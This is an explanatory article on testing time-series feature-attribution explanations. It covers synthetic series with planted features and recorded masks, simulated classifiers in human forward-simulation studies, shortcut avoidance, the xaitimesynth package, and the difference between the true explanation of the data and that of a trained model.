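# Using synthetic time series with known decision boundaries to study explanations without a real AI model

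## Why explanations of a trained model are hard to check

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research that tries to show people why an AI system made a particular decision. Its explanations vary in accuracy, and a more accurate one would be expected to give its reader a better understanding of the system. This is hard to test because a researcher who wants to compare accurate explanations with inaccurate ones must first know what the accurate explanation is, and researchers cannot get that from an ordinary AI model. Some researchers avoid this problem by creating artificial time series for which they decide the accurate explanation themselves, and by using a fictional AI that exists only in the instructions they give to participants.

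A time series is a sequence of measurements in order of time, such as an electrocardiogram (ECG), which traces the heart's electrical activity. Time series classification sorts such sequences into classes. For example, aeon's *Time Series Classification*, the introductory guide to an open-source library of classifiers, describes a model that predicts from an ECG reading whether a patient is sick. Each recording in *Topological Feature Extraction of Scanty Time Series Data* (2026) is a single heartbeat, stored as 188 numbers and labelled normal or abnormal. To train a classifier, a programmer runs a procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels as often as possible. The model can then sort heartbeats that nobody has labelled.

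In training, a model learns a decision boundary, the rule that divides inputs of one class from inputs of another. Some boundaries are easy to state. If a nurse calls any resting pulse above 100 fast, the boundary is the number 100. A heartbeat recorded as 188 measurements is a point in a space of 188 dimensions, and the boundary is a surface through that space, possibly a very crumpled one. In a neural network, thousands or millions of internal numbers together determine this surface. Running the model shows which side a given heartbeat falls on, but nobody can work out the rule by reading those numbers.

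The usual remedy is a feature attribution, an explanation that scores each part of the input by its importance to a decision. For a heartbeat x = (x₁, …, x₁₈₈), the attribution is a list e = (e₁, …, e₁₈₈) with one score per measurement. Software often draws the scores as a heatmap, colouring the trace more strongly where they are higher, so that a cardiologist can see which part of the trace supposedly mattered.

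Many attribution methods compute scores by altering the input. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, write the importance of a stretch S of a time series as f(x) − f(x∖S), where f(x) is the model's output for the original series and f(x∖S) is its output after S is altered. Suppose a model gives a heartbeat a 0.9 probability of being abnormal, and the probability falls to 0.3 when the tall central spike is flattened. The spike then scores 0.6. If flattening the quiet stretch before the spike doesn't change the probability, that stretch scores zero.

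### The missing answer key

A model's predictions can be checked against known answers. If a model predicts from a heartbeat recording whether a patient has a disease, a programmer can hold back some labelled recordings and count how many the model gets right. The aeon guide does this with outlines of arrowheads, which archaeologists sort by shape. It trains three classifiers on the same 36 outlines and tests them on 175 others. They score 72%, 76% and 87%, so they can be ranked on this test without dispute.

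The data has no such column of right answers for explanations. The label "abnormal" records what was wrong with the patient, but not which of the 188 measurements influenced the model. In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) ran four well-known attribution methods on a single prediction, in which a neural network classed a patient as diabetic. The methods disagreed. According to SHAP, the patient's body mass index counted against the diagnosis, while according to Integrated Gradients it counted in favour. Rawal and colleagues point out that real situations offer no source of correct explanations to check these against.

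One reason explanations are hard to check is that "importance" can mean more than one thing, even to someone who knows the classifier's rule. Suppose a classifier calls a heartbeat abnormal if it contains either of two bumps, and a particular heartbeat contains both. Flattening one bump doesn't change the output, because the other is still there, so the formula above gives each bump a score of zero. A method that divides the credit between them would give each a half. Both answers follow from sensible definitions of importance, but they would look contradictory to a researcher who had only the heatmaps.

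Peter, Gumpfer and colleagues (2026), in *Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification*, trained a neural network to tell healthy ECGs from those of patients with right bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's electrical conduction that leaves a characteristic "M" shape in part of the trace. The network classified 96.98% of the test recordings correctly. They then explained its predictions with Integrated Gradients, which moves step by step from a blank signal to the actual one and adds up how strongly the output responds to each measurement along the way. They ran it in two software packages with the same settings.

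The two packages produced conflicting heatmaps for the same method. Over 443 recordings, the average rank correlation between their scores was −0.14, where 1 means the same order of importance and 0 means no relation, and no recording reached 0.5. Four other methods agreed across packages, so this result does not prove that attribution software is unreliable in general. But the network's accuracy was the same whichever package was used, so accuracy can't be used to decide which heatmap to trust.

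In Peter and colleagues' printed example, only one of the two heatmaps highlights the "M" that a cardiologist looks for. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes plausibility, which is how well an explanation fits what people already believe, from correctness, which is how accurately it shows what drives a classifier's decision. Many authors call correctness faithfulness or fidelity. Highlighting the "M" makes the heatmap more plausible, but the heatmap is correct only if the network's output depends on the "M".

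Suppose a hospital had recorded most of its sick patients on one old machine that adds a faint hum to the trace. A network could reach high accuracy by detecting the hum. A correct explanation would then highlight the hum, and any cardiologist would call that explanation nonsense, while a heatmap drawn neatly over the "M" would look excellent but be false. Nauta and colleagues stress that when an explanation looks odd, the fault may lie in the model or in the explanation, and inspecting the explanation cannot show which. A sensible-looking explanation does not prove much either. The same paper cites work on image classifiers in which the heatmaps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines and has no connection to the model.

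Asking experts to mark the important regions in advance does not help either. DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, notes in its online catalogue of evaluation methods that comparing an explanation with human annotations measures only its plausibility, since the model may have learned a spurious pattern or a valid one that the annotators did not consider.

### Two ways of evaluating explanations

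Researchers still evaluate explanations, with either computed metrics or people. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) introduced the standard division and calls evaluation by computed metrics "functionally-grounded". In this kind of evaluation, a program scores the explanation by a formal criterion, without human subjects. Evaluation with people may involve experts doing a real task, such as doctors making diagnoses, or lay people doing a simplified one.

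Computed metrics take little effort to compute, and a survey by Dembinsky and colleagues, summarised by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, counted more than 400 of them. A common type, the perturbation metric, alters the parts of the input that the explanation marks as important and measures how much the model's output changes. If the output hardly moves, the explanation gets a poor score. This is reasonable, but there is no neutral way to remove part of a heartbeat. Replacing the spike with a flat line produces a heartbeat unlike anything in the training data, and the model's response to it may reveal little about how it treats ordinary ones. Many of the explanation methods being judged also produce their scores by altering the input, and Rawal and colleagues suspect that such metrics may simply favour the methods that share their assumptions.

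Miró-Nicolau and colleagues argue that explanations are hard to check because there is no outside reference to compare them with. They liken this to grading a program that sorts objects into groups when nobody knows the true groups. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 people who had used explanation methods in their own projects, and 15 said that one of their difficulties was not knowing how to check an explanation's quality.

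Evaluation with people can avoid some of this difficulty because it measures the reader's understanding rather than the explanation's correctness. One task that Doshi-Velez and Kim propose for measuring understanding is forward simulation, in which a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts what the AI will decide. The prediction counts as right if it matches the AI's output, even when the AI is mistaken. For example, if a model wrongly classes a healthy heartbeat as abnormal, a participant who answers "abnormal" is marked correct. Anyone can check these predictions by running the model, but the resulting scores don't establish whether the explanation was correct.

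Studies with people are slow and expensive, and some researchers reviewed by Nauta and colleagues object that participants favor simple, familiar-looking explanations over truer ones. That objection applies most to studies that ask people which explanation they like. It applies much less to forward simulation, where participants predict the model's output and liking an explanation does not count in its favor. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought computed metrics were most appropriate after experiments with people had validated that kind of explanation.

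Few papers on explainable AI evaluate their explanations with people. In the largest count of such evaluations, *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched the Scopus database of scientific literature and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had a title or abstract that suggested an evaluation with people. The team read those and found that 128, or 0.7% of all the papers, contained one.

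The true share is probably higher. The search looked for "human" or "user" next to words such as "experiment", "trial" and "interview", but not "study". It would therefore have missed a paper whose abstract mentioned a "user study" and used none of the other phrases, or one that mentioned its participants only in the main text. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that such errors are possible, but note that even a tenfold undercount would raise the share to only 7%.

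Counts based on narrower sets of papers are higher. Nauta and colleagues examined 312 papers that introduced new explanation methods at major conferences between 2014 and 2020, and found that one in five had evaluated the method with users. One in three offered only individual examples. For 2023 and 2024, Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to review 617 explainability papers from the three leading machine learning conferences. By its answers, 11% of the papers included user studies and 56% claimed to test faithfulness. These figures are rough, since the model's answers matched the researchers' own reading in 88% of a sample of 25, but the gap between them is too wide to be the result of misreading. For the top conferences, a tenth to a fifth therefore seems a fairer estimate of the share of papers with user studies than 0.7%, which describes the literature at large.

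Not every study with people is informative, either. Of the 128 that Suh and colleagues found, 13 did not report how many people took part, and many did little more than ask participants whether the explanation seemed explainable to them. *What-If Explanations Over Time* (2026), a survey of explanations that show how a time series would have to differ for the prediction to change, finds that most work so far has focused on algorithms and little on the people who will read the results.

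### The assumption between them

Researchers improve explanation methods using computed scores and seldom test them with people, which assumes that more correct explanations lead to better human understanding. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* because nobody had done so with correctness at controlled levels. Earlier experiments had compared correct explanations with plainly wrong ones, or compared methods whose heatmaps differed in appearance as well as correctness. Participants could also often work out the task without the explanation.

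An explanation that misrepresents the model plausibly misleads its readers, but Baer and colleagues give reasons why this might not hold at every level of correctness. A small loss of correctness may be too slight to notice, or may affect a part of the heatmap that readers ignore. People may also learn well from an imperfect explanation as long as it keeps enough of the useful information, and go wrong only when the errors pass some threshold. In either case, a researcher could work hard to raise a correctness score from, say, 85% to 95% without helping anyone who reads the heatmaps.

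Real datasets rarely record which time points drive a prediction, as Baer (2026) notes in *xaitimesynth*, which presents a software package for generating artificial datasets. In their experiment, Baer and colleagues therefore plant a pattern at a known place in each artificial series, and that pattern alone determines whether the series belongs to Class A or Class B. They present the class label to participants as an AI's decision, but they use a simulated classifier with no trained model, whose decisions are the labels fixed when the data were generated. Because the label depends only on the planted pattern, the true explanation of each decision is the pattern's location. The researchers draw the heatmap from that location, accurately for some participants and off by a chosen amount for others, and then use forward simulation to measure how well each group can predict the supposed AI's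 decisions.

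## How the synthetic time series are built

Each series in Baer and colleagues' experiment is the sum of two parts, x = n + f. The background n is random movement that has nothing to do with the class. The deciding feature f is a short pattern that differs between the classes and equals zero outside its window, the stretch of time points where the program plants it. The program adds the two parts point by point. It also records the ground truth mask, a list as long as the series with a 1 for every time point inside the window and a 0 for every other. A made-up series of eight points shows the arithmetic:

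| Time point | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background n | 0.0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Deciding feature f | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Series x | 0.0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Mask | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The program has to record the mask while it generates the series, because nobody can later separate the background from what was added to it. The fifth value, 0.9, could also be a background value of 0.9 with nothing added. Real recordings have the same problem because they contain only the sum.

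### The series in the 2026 experiment

Baer and colleagues' series have 200 time points. The background is a random walk, in which each value equals the previous one plus a small random step of size 0.15. The feature that determines the class is a peak of height 1 in Class A and a valley of depth 1 in Class B. It covers 30 time points, or 15% of the series, at a random position.

Suppose the program is making a Class A series and picks a window that starts at point 84. The feature f is then zero up to point 83, forms a peak from point 84 to point 113, and is zero again from point 114 on. The mask has ones from point 84 to point 113. The simulated classifier's "decision" is A.

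A participant who sees only the curve will have trouble finding this peak, because the walk also produces peaks. The variances of independent steps add, so the walk's change over 30 steps has a standard deviation of 0.15 × √30 ≈ 0.82. In more than a fifth of 30-step stretches, the walk moves by more than 1, the height of the planted peak.

A peak has to come back down, so a fairer comparison than drift is how far the middle of a stretch bulges away from a straight line between its two ends. For a random walk, the standard deviation of this bulge is half that of the drift, or 0.41 over 30 steps. The planted peak is larger than most natural bulges of the same width, so someone who knew to look for a bump exactly 30 points wide would have a fair chance of spotting it. But participants have to work out the pattern for themselves, and wider stretches of the walk bulge more. Over 100 steps, the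 standard deviation is 0.75, and nearly one stretch in five bulges by more than 1.

Baer and colleagues chose the sizes so that the feature would not be obvious without the heatmap. They did not test this on a group that saw no heatmap, so the evidence for it is their calibration and arithmetic like that above.

The walk that hides the feature sometimes dips just where the program adds a peak, and the two partly cancel. Baer and colleagues note that some series may therefore be ambiguous even to someone who applies the rule perfectly, so the best possible score may be below 100%. The reduction is probably small. If the peak is highest in the middle of its window and falls to zero at the ends, the walk cancels it completely in fewer than 1 series in 100. People judging by eye will make more mistakes than that.

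Baer and colleagues also used time series instead of images to make participants depend on the heatmap. Someone who sees a photograph of a sparrow can predict that a competent classifier will answer "bird" even if the heatmap is bad, and this seems to have happened in some image studies. A random walk with a bump in it contains nothing participants would recognise, and the axes have no labels, so participants can't draw on what they know about heartbeats or share prices.

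Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) point out in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* that people can judge by eye whether a heatmap on a photograph covers the right object, but can't do this with a time series that has many channels (measurements taken side by side). Earlier researchers saw this as a nuisance, but it is an advantage in an experiment on whether people learn from explanations.

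With a real time series, people could rely on what they already know. A cardiologist shown an ECG, for example, would look for familiar shapes. Researchers could probably also make images that nobody recognises, for instance by hiding a faint blob in grey static. But curves are more convenient because a feature's position lies along only one axis, so a researcher can make a heatmap wrong by a chosen amount by sliding the heatmap sideways.

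### Guarding against shortcuts

A shortcut is an unintended difference between classes that lets a model or a person classify without using the deciding feature. Several choices in Baer and colleagues' recipe each rule out a shortcut.

Baer and colleagues choose the location of the peak or valley at random, independently of the class, so participants have to examine the curve under the coloured region. If the peak of Class A always came early in the series and the valley of Class B always came late, a participant could answer every question correctly by checking which end of the heatmap was coloured. The researchers would then wrongly conclude that the participant had learned a rule about peaks and valleys from the explanations. Even if location only tended to differ by class, with 80% of Class A features and 20% of Class B features coming early, the guess "early means A" would be right 80%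 of the time.

If the window had the same fixed location in both classes, participants might learn where to look after a few rounds of feedback, even though the location would not reveal the class. They would then no longer need the heatmap, and its correctness would hardly matter. With random placement, a window of 30 points can start at any of 171 positions in a series of 200.

The two windows are equally long because the heatmap shows their length. If valleys covered 60 points and peaks 30, a broad coloured band would mean Class B. The peak and the valley are also the same size. A valley of depth 2 would often stand out from the walk, so a participant could often identify either class by answering B on seeing a deep dip and A otherwise. Each class needs its own feature. If Class B were a random walk with nothing added, its correct heatmap would be blank, and participants would soon learn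 that blank means B.

Each phase of the experiment has equal numbers of Class A and Class B series, so guessing gives 50% on average. If 14 of the 20 test series belonged to Class A, a participant who noticed that A was more common could score 70% by answering A every time.

With these choices, turning a Class A series upside down produces an ordinary Class B series. The peak becomes a valley of the same size and width, and the background becomes another random walk, just as likely as the first if upward and downward steps are equally likely. The class can therefore be identified only from differences between up and down, not from properties that stay the same when the curve is flipped, such as its roughness, its overall spread, or the place and width of the feature.

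One such difference remains outside the window. A peak raises the average of the whole series and a valley lowers it, by at most 30 × 1/200 = 0.15. But the average of a 200-step random walk has a standard deviation of about 1.2, so this clue is almost useless.

The same clue, the average of a series, can be decisive when the background varies less. In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) planted features in 150 points of Gaussian noise, where every value is an independent random draw with standard deviation 1. One of their features is a level shift, which raises every value in its window by a constant. In one data set the shift has height 2 in both classes but lasts 30 points in one class and 60 in the other. It raises the average of the series by 0.4 in the first class and 0.8 in the second, while the noise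 gives that average a standard deviation of only 0.08. A program that used only the average would sort about 99% of the raw series correctly without locating the shift. Before training, the team standardized each series by subtracting its average and dividing by its spread, which removes this clue.

The team deliberately made the features in that study unequal. They used four shapes: the level shift, a smooth pulse, a wave and a steady rise. For each shape, they made one pair of classes that differed in height (1 against 2) and one pair that differed in length (30 points against 60), which gave eight data sets. They trained neural networks on these, ran three attribution methods, and scored how well the attributions matched the masks. In seven of the eight data sets, the attributions matched the mask better in the class with the taller or longer feature, which an average over both classes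 would have hidden. Equal features are therefore useful even when no person is involved, because with unequal ones a method may explain one class well and the other badly only because their features differ in size.

### Other ways to plant the answer

Ismail and colleagues built their data to compare attribution methods, and later researchers adopted their design. Each sample is a grid of 50 channels by 50 time steps. They filled the grid with background values and chose a region to be "informative". They then added a constant, normally 1, to the values in that region for the positive class and subtracted it for the negative class. They made 70 data sets using seven kinds of background, which ranged from plain noise to noisy waves and processes in which each value depends on earlier ones.

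In some data sets the region is a box in the middle of the grid, and in others the box moves from sample to sample. "Rare time" data sets confine the region to a few time steps and "rare feature" data sets to a few channels, with less than 5% of the values informative. In the "positional" data sets, the class depends on the region's position, not on the added constant. Position would be a shortcut that ruins Baer and colleagues' experiment, but here it is the intended rule, because what counts as a shortcut depends on which feature the researcher has chosen to decide the class.

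In a grid of time steps and channels, an explanation can also identify the correct time steps but the wrong channels. Ismail and colleagues found that many methods did this, marking nearly every channel at the correct time steps as important.

The design's weakness is that its larger regions repeat the same information many times. The normal-sized box covers more than 35% of the grid, or over 875 values. With a Gaussian noise background, the sign of a single informative value gives the correct class 84% of the time, and the sign of the average of nine gives it 99.9% of the time. A model could therefore classify almost perfectly from nine values and ignore the rest of the box, but the mask would still mark the whole box as important. Ismail and colleagues acknowledge that a model may not need every informative value. Their small boxes, which cover less than 10% of the grid, reduce the repetition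 but don't remove it. *XTSC-Bench* (2023), a test suite for explanation methods, reuses the design for 60 data sets with one channel and 60 with many.

A known background also provides a fairly neutral way to remove part of the input when computing perturbation metrics. Ismail and colleagues replace the marked values with new samples from the process that generated the background, so that the altered series still resembles the rest of the data.

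A second family of data sets, which dates from 2023, uses more complicated rules. Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *TimeSAE*, describe how they work:

- FreqShapes has spikes that point up or down and recur every 10 or every 17 time steps. The four combinations are the four classes, and the mask marks the spikes.
- SeqComb contains two separate stretches of 10 to 20 points, each with a rising or a falling trend. The classes are two rising trends, two falling trends, a rising trend followed by a falling one, and no trends at all. One version has a single channel, and the other scatters the trends over several.
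- LowVar has an unusually quiet stretch in an otherwise noisy series. The class depends on the average level of that stretch and on which channel it is in.

These rules make it less clear what the mask should mark than a single peak or valley does. In SeqComb, neither trend alone determines the class, because the other may be rising or falling. The class without trends is defined by their absence, so the mask has nothing to mark. In FreqShapes, the class depends partly on the distance between spikes, but the mask covers only the spikes and not the gaps. LowVar also can't be built by adding a fixed pattern to the background, because that doesn't reduce the noise's variance, so the program has to replace the background in the window.

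*Beyond Sufficiency* (2026) tests a new explanation method on three of these data sets, and *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses all four, counting the two versions of SeqComb separately. Zheng and colleagues score each method by the area under its precision-recall curve, a localization metric on which a perfect match with the mask gets 1. Their scores depend heavily on what the researcher has planted. Integrated Gradients gets 0.87 on LowVar but only 0.33 on the many-channel version of SeqComb. Part of that gap may come from the share of points that the mask marks, which affects this score, but a researcher who tested the method only on LowVar would judge it very differently from one who used only the many-channel SeqComb.

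All of these designs are meant for evaluating software, so the features did not need to be hard for people to see. Most people would notice a row of regular spikes without help, so FreqShapes is a poor choice for an experiment in which participants are supposed to depend on the heatmap, even if it works well for comparing algorithms.

### The xaitimesynth package

Until recently, each research group wrote its own generator. Baer made xaitimesynth, a free Python package, to replace this repeated work, and the 2026 experiment used it to generate its series. For each class, the researcher specifies the background, the feature, the length of the feature window and whether its location is random. The package then generates the series, records a mask for each one and optionally normalizes the values. Its built-in backgrounds include several kinds of noise, random walks, seasonal waves and trends,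 and its features include peaks, troughs and smooth pulses. Any of these can be used as a background or a feature, and researchers can add their own. For series with several channels, the package can place the feature windows at the same time in every channel or independently in each.

A researcher can store the whole definition in a short text file, and others can use it to regenerate the data. Changing the random seed, the number that starts the random draws, produces new series that follow the same rules. These can be used, for example, to test a model on data it has not seen.

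Baer's comparison of packages lists two that generate time series, TimeSynth and GluonTS, but neither records where a deciding feature is. Another, Time Interpret, computes attributions and scores them against known locations but does not generate the data. xaitimesynth both generates the data and scores the attributions. One of its localization metrics is the share of the total attribution that falls inside the feature's window, and another is whether the highest-scoring time point falls there.

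According to xaitimesynth's *Package Overview*, the data is mainly meant for evaluating feature attribution methods, which normally involves training a model on the data and explaining that model. But the package can generate series and masks without machine learning software, and an experiment with a simulated classifier requires only these.

The researcher has to avoid introducing shortcuts, because the package allows a different background for each class. If Class A had a smooth background and Class B a jagged one, any other part of the curve could be used to identify the class, but the mask would still mark only the planted window. Baer warns that a model trained on data with such a flaw may learn the flaw instead of the feature.

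## The true explanation of the data and the true explanation of the model

Researchers often use "ground truth" to mean the planted feature recorded in the mask, but they also use it for the part of the input that a particular model uses. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues distinguish the ground truth of the data, which is the feature responsible for the label, from the ground truth of the model, which is whatever influences its output, including any irrelevant pattern it relies on. In the example of the hospital machine's hum, the network's output is explained by the hum, even though the "M" shape explains the label.

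Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, drew a similar distinction for attribution methods based on Shapley values, a formula from game theory that divides credit among players. They argue that the right choice depends on the application, and their examples are credit risk and biological discovery. Someone refused a loan wants to know what the bank's model used. A biologist who trains a model on patients' genes is usually more interested in the disease than in the model. This choice is not always available. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) presents a method for people who have a model's predictions but cannot run the model, so its explanations can only be true to the data.

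An experiment on whether people understand an AI needs the true explanation of the model, but a data generator records only the true explanation of the data. A researcher who wants to use the generator's mask therefore needs a reason to think the two explanations are the same.

### From accuracy to the planted feature

Researchers who train a model on synthetic data usually rely on the following argument:

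1. Only the planted feature carries information about the class.
2. The model classifies the data accurately.
3. Therefore the model uses the planted feature, and a correct explanation of the model will match the mask.

According to DFKI, the "central assumption" of such comparisons is that a model that predicts accurately does so for the intended reasons. For example, *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026), a study of heatmaps for image classifiers, uses test images of circles, squares and triangles on backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. It assumes that a model trained on these images will base its decisions on the shapes.

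The researcher can ensure that only the planted feature carries class information, as long as the generator introduces no shortcut. In their survey *Unifying VXAI* (2025), Dembinsky and colleagues accept comparison with synthetic ground truth as a test of correctness if the data allow exactly one reason for each label. DFKI's catalogue lists several datasets that do not meet this condition.

If the condition holds, a model that ignored the planted window would have no information about the class and would be right half the time, so any model that does better must use something in the window. But a correct explanation will match the mask only if the model uses all of the planted feature and nothing else.

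Suppose that Class A has a pulse that raises points 81 to 110 by 1, and Class B has one that lowers them by 1. The background is noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. One model averages points 81 to 90 and outputs "A" if the result is above zero. The noise in that average has a standard deviation of only about 0.06, so the model almost never makes a mistake. A perfect explanation of this model would highlight only the 10 points it uses, a third of the 30-point mask. A heatmap that highlighted all 30 points would match the mask exactly, even though the model ignores 20 of them.

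Some localization metrics would not penalize the correct heatmap in this example. One is the share of the attribution that falls inside the window, which is 100% for this heatmap. But a heatmap that highlighted only points 101 to 110 would also score 100%, even though the model uses none of those points.

A researcher can strengthen the argument by making the task harder. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the pulse a height of only 0.3, averaging 10 points gives the correct class 83% of the time, averaging 20 gives 91%, and averaging all 30 gives 95%. A model that reaches 95% must therefore be using nearly the whole pulse. Accuracy indicates which points a model uses only when using fewer points would lower it.

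Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) apply a similar idea in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, modifying existing datasets so that a model has to rely on certain features. As Carmichael and Scheirer (2021) explain in *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, the reasoning is that the modified features must matter more to the model as long as they raise its accuracy. Such a rise is better evidence of what the model uses than high accuracy alone, but it doesn't show that the model uses every part of those features.

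An accurate model may also use points outside the mask, even if those points carry no information about the class by themselves. Suppose the 30-point pulse has height 1 and is added to a random walk that starts at zero and moves in steps of 0.15. After 100 steps, the walk has a standard deviation of 1.5, so the values in the window often don't make clear whether the program has raised or lowered them. A model that uses only the window can be right at most 75% of the time. A model that also subtracts the last value before the window removes almost all of the walk's drift and is nearly always right. A correct explanation of this second model would highlight a point that the mask leaves out. The problem is smaller for a peak that rises gradually from zero, because the ends of its window show the level of the background.

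High accuracy is also measured over a whole dataset, whereas a heatmap explains one decision. If a model wrongly assigns a Class A series to Class B, perhaps because of a dip in the background, the mask still marks the planted peak. DFKI's catalogue therefore repeats a recommendation to score explanations only when the model's prediction is correct and confident.

### Equally accurate models that use different features

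Two models can make the same decisions for different reasons. In the example with the weak noise, a model that averages points 101 to 110 would be as accurate as the one that averages points 81 to 90, but their correct explanations would share no points. Many models of the same type can be equally accurate while using different information. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

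*AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this with a trained network. The dataset had two classes with one image each. The first image showed a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one near the top left edge. The second showed a round object in the centre and another near the lower right edge. The team counted both objects in each image as the planted feature. The network learned to classify both images with 100% accuracy.

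Zhang and colleagues then cut each image into two, one with only the central object and one with only the object at the edge. The network still got 100% on the edge objects, but only 50% on the central ones, no better than guessing. They conclude that it had completely ignored the centre. That conclusion is a little strong, because the network had never seen an image with an object missing, and 50% here means one right answer out of two. But the edge objects alone were enough for perfect accuracy, so perfect accuracy on the original images could not have shown that the network used both objects. An experiment with two training images cannot show how often this happens in larger datasets.

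*The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) gives another example, with a small neural network trained on synthetic data. The importance scores taken from the data generator do not match how the trained network classifies the inputs.

Rawal and colleagues turn this into a general objection. They argue that a metric should be able to give a different explanation the best score when the model changes, a requirement they call model relativism. A benchmark that stores one correct answer for each input cannot meet this requirement, because the answer stays the same whichever model the researcher is explaining. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) likewise write in their textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that the true explanation depends on both the input and the model, but that a comparison with a marked location leaves out the model.

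The objection applies to every localization metric that uses a fixed mask. Rawal and colleagues also apply it to six metrics that compare an explanation with a reference by the order or sign of its most important features. Their example is a linear model of two inputs, y = β₀ + β₁X₁ + β₂X₂, with the coefficients β₁ and β₂ as the true explanation. The first input has 99 times the weight of the second if the coefficients are 0.99 and 0.01, but almost the same weight if they are 0.99 and 0.98. Each of the six metrics gives a particular explanation the same score in both cases, because the coefficients have the same order and signs.

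That example is a criticism of the metrics, since comparing the sizes of the scores would show the difference. With a fixed mask, no metric would help, because the reference contains no information about the model.

Perturbation metrics meet the requirement because they run the model, but Rawal and colleagues show that such metrics can inherently favour one explanation. Suppose a metric adds random noise to an input many times and checks how well the importance scores predict the resulting outputs. An explanation fitted to those same noisy inputs then gets the best possible score. With a common choice of noise and error measure, this is the explanation produced by LIME, a popular method that fits a simple linear model to the outputs around one input.

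Their alternative, AXE, needs neither a reference answer nor altered inputs. It takes the features that an explanation ranks highest, finds other real inputs with similar values for those features, and checks whether the model gave them the same output. Rawal and colleagues tested it on models that an adversary had built to decide by a protected attribute, such as race, and to keep LIME or SHAP from revealing it. AXE scored the explanation that revealed the attribute higher in all 10 tests, while two perturbation metrics failed in 3 and 7 of them.

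AXE would not solve the problem of the 30-point pulse, however. The first model's output always matches the class, and each part of the pulse reveals the class, so points 101 to 110 predict the output perfectly even though the model doesn't use them. AXE measures which features predict a model's decisions, and when several features carry the same information, these can differ from the features the model uses.

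### Removing parts of the input

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues measure what a trained model uses by removing parts of the input, and they use data from which parts can be removed cleanly. They start from FunnyBirds, a collection of artificial bird images. Each bird has parts such as a beak, wings and a tail, and the combination of parts determines its class.

They turn each bird into a time series by reducing it to a silhouette and following its outline. The value at each step is the distance from the outline to a fixed centre, and the series have up to 1,251 points. Some of the original 50 classes differed only in colour, so 47 remain. To measure the importance of a wing, they delete it from the picture, convert the new silhouette into a series, and calculate the drop in the model's output. In FunnyBirds, the training images also include birds with missing parts, so that removing a part does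 not produce a kind of image the model was never trained on.

This is still an imperfect way to remove part of a time series. The team keeps the same centre for both silhouettes so that the distances remain comparable. But the outline of a bird without a wing may have a different length, which may shift the points after the wing to earlier or later positions. The change in output would then reflect this shift as well as the missing wing.

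The classifier was not very accurate. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its predictions for a class that are right with the share of the class's members it finds, was 0.63 out of 1. With 47 classes, this is far better than guessing but too low for the usual argument from accuracy. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues reply that their ground truth does not depend on accuracy, since they measure what the model does, whether it is right or wrong. This is an advantage over a fixed mask.

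They then compared the results of several attribution methods with the measured importance. Their similarity score scales both sets of importance values to sum to 1, then adds up the smaller of the two values at every point, so a perfect match scores 1. A separate ranking score measures whether important points receive higher values than randomly chosen ones. Random heatmaps get about 0.5 on this score.

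| Attribution method | Similarity | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.522 | 0.709 |
| LIME | 0.442 | 0.646 |
| T-SHAP, window version | 0.424 | 0.490 |
| T-SHAP, region version | 0.386 | 0.490 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.007 | 0.500 |

None of the methods came close to a perfect match. RISE, which did best, hides random stretches of the series and records how the output changes. KernelSHAP treats every time point as a separate feature, and the team suggests it may have failed because neighbouring points depend on each other.

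The ranking of the methods may partly reflect how the team defined importance, since both RISE and the ground truth measure the effect of hiding stretches of the input. The same study's results for tables of numbers show this more clearly. There the inputs range from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and a feature's importance is the change in output when its value drops by one step. This is almost the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with the input. The gradient-based attribution method scored 0.98 for similarity, while the next best scored 0.78. The study's ground truth therefore describes the model accurately, but only under one definition of importance.

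Removing whole parts also can't show which points within a part matter. If a researcher removed the entire 30-point pulse, the output would change and the pulse would correctly count as important, whether the model used 10 of the pulse's points or all 30.

### Models with a known rule

Zhang and colleagues built a network whose rule they knew, rather than measuring what a trained network does. They set its weights, the internal numbers that training normally adjusts, by hand. The network's task is to find the most common colour among the coloured patches in an image.

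The building block is an operation called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. For whole numbers x, the expression ReLU(ReLU(x − 4) − ReLU(x − 5)) equals 1 if x is greater than 4 and 0 otherwise. Replacing 4 and 5 with 5 and 6 gives a test for whether x is greater than 5. Subtracting the second result from the first gives 1 only if x is 5. Computer images store each colour as three whole numbers, so three such detectors together can recognize a colour. Further layers count the pixels of each colour. One of the finished networks has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, comparable in size to a small trained network.

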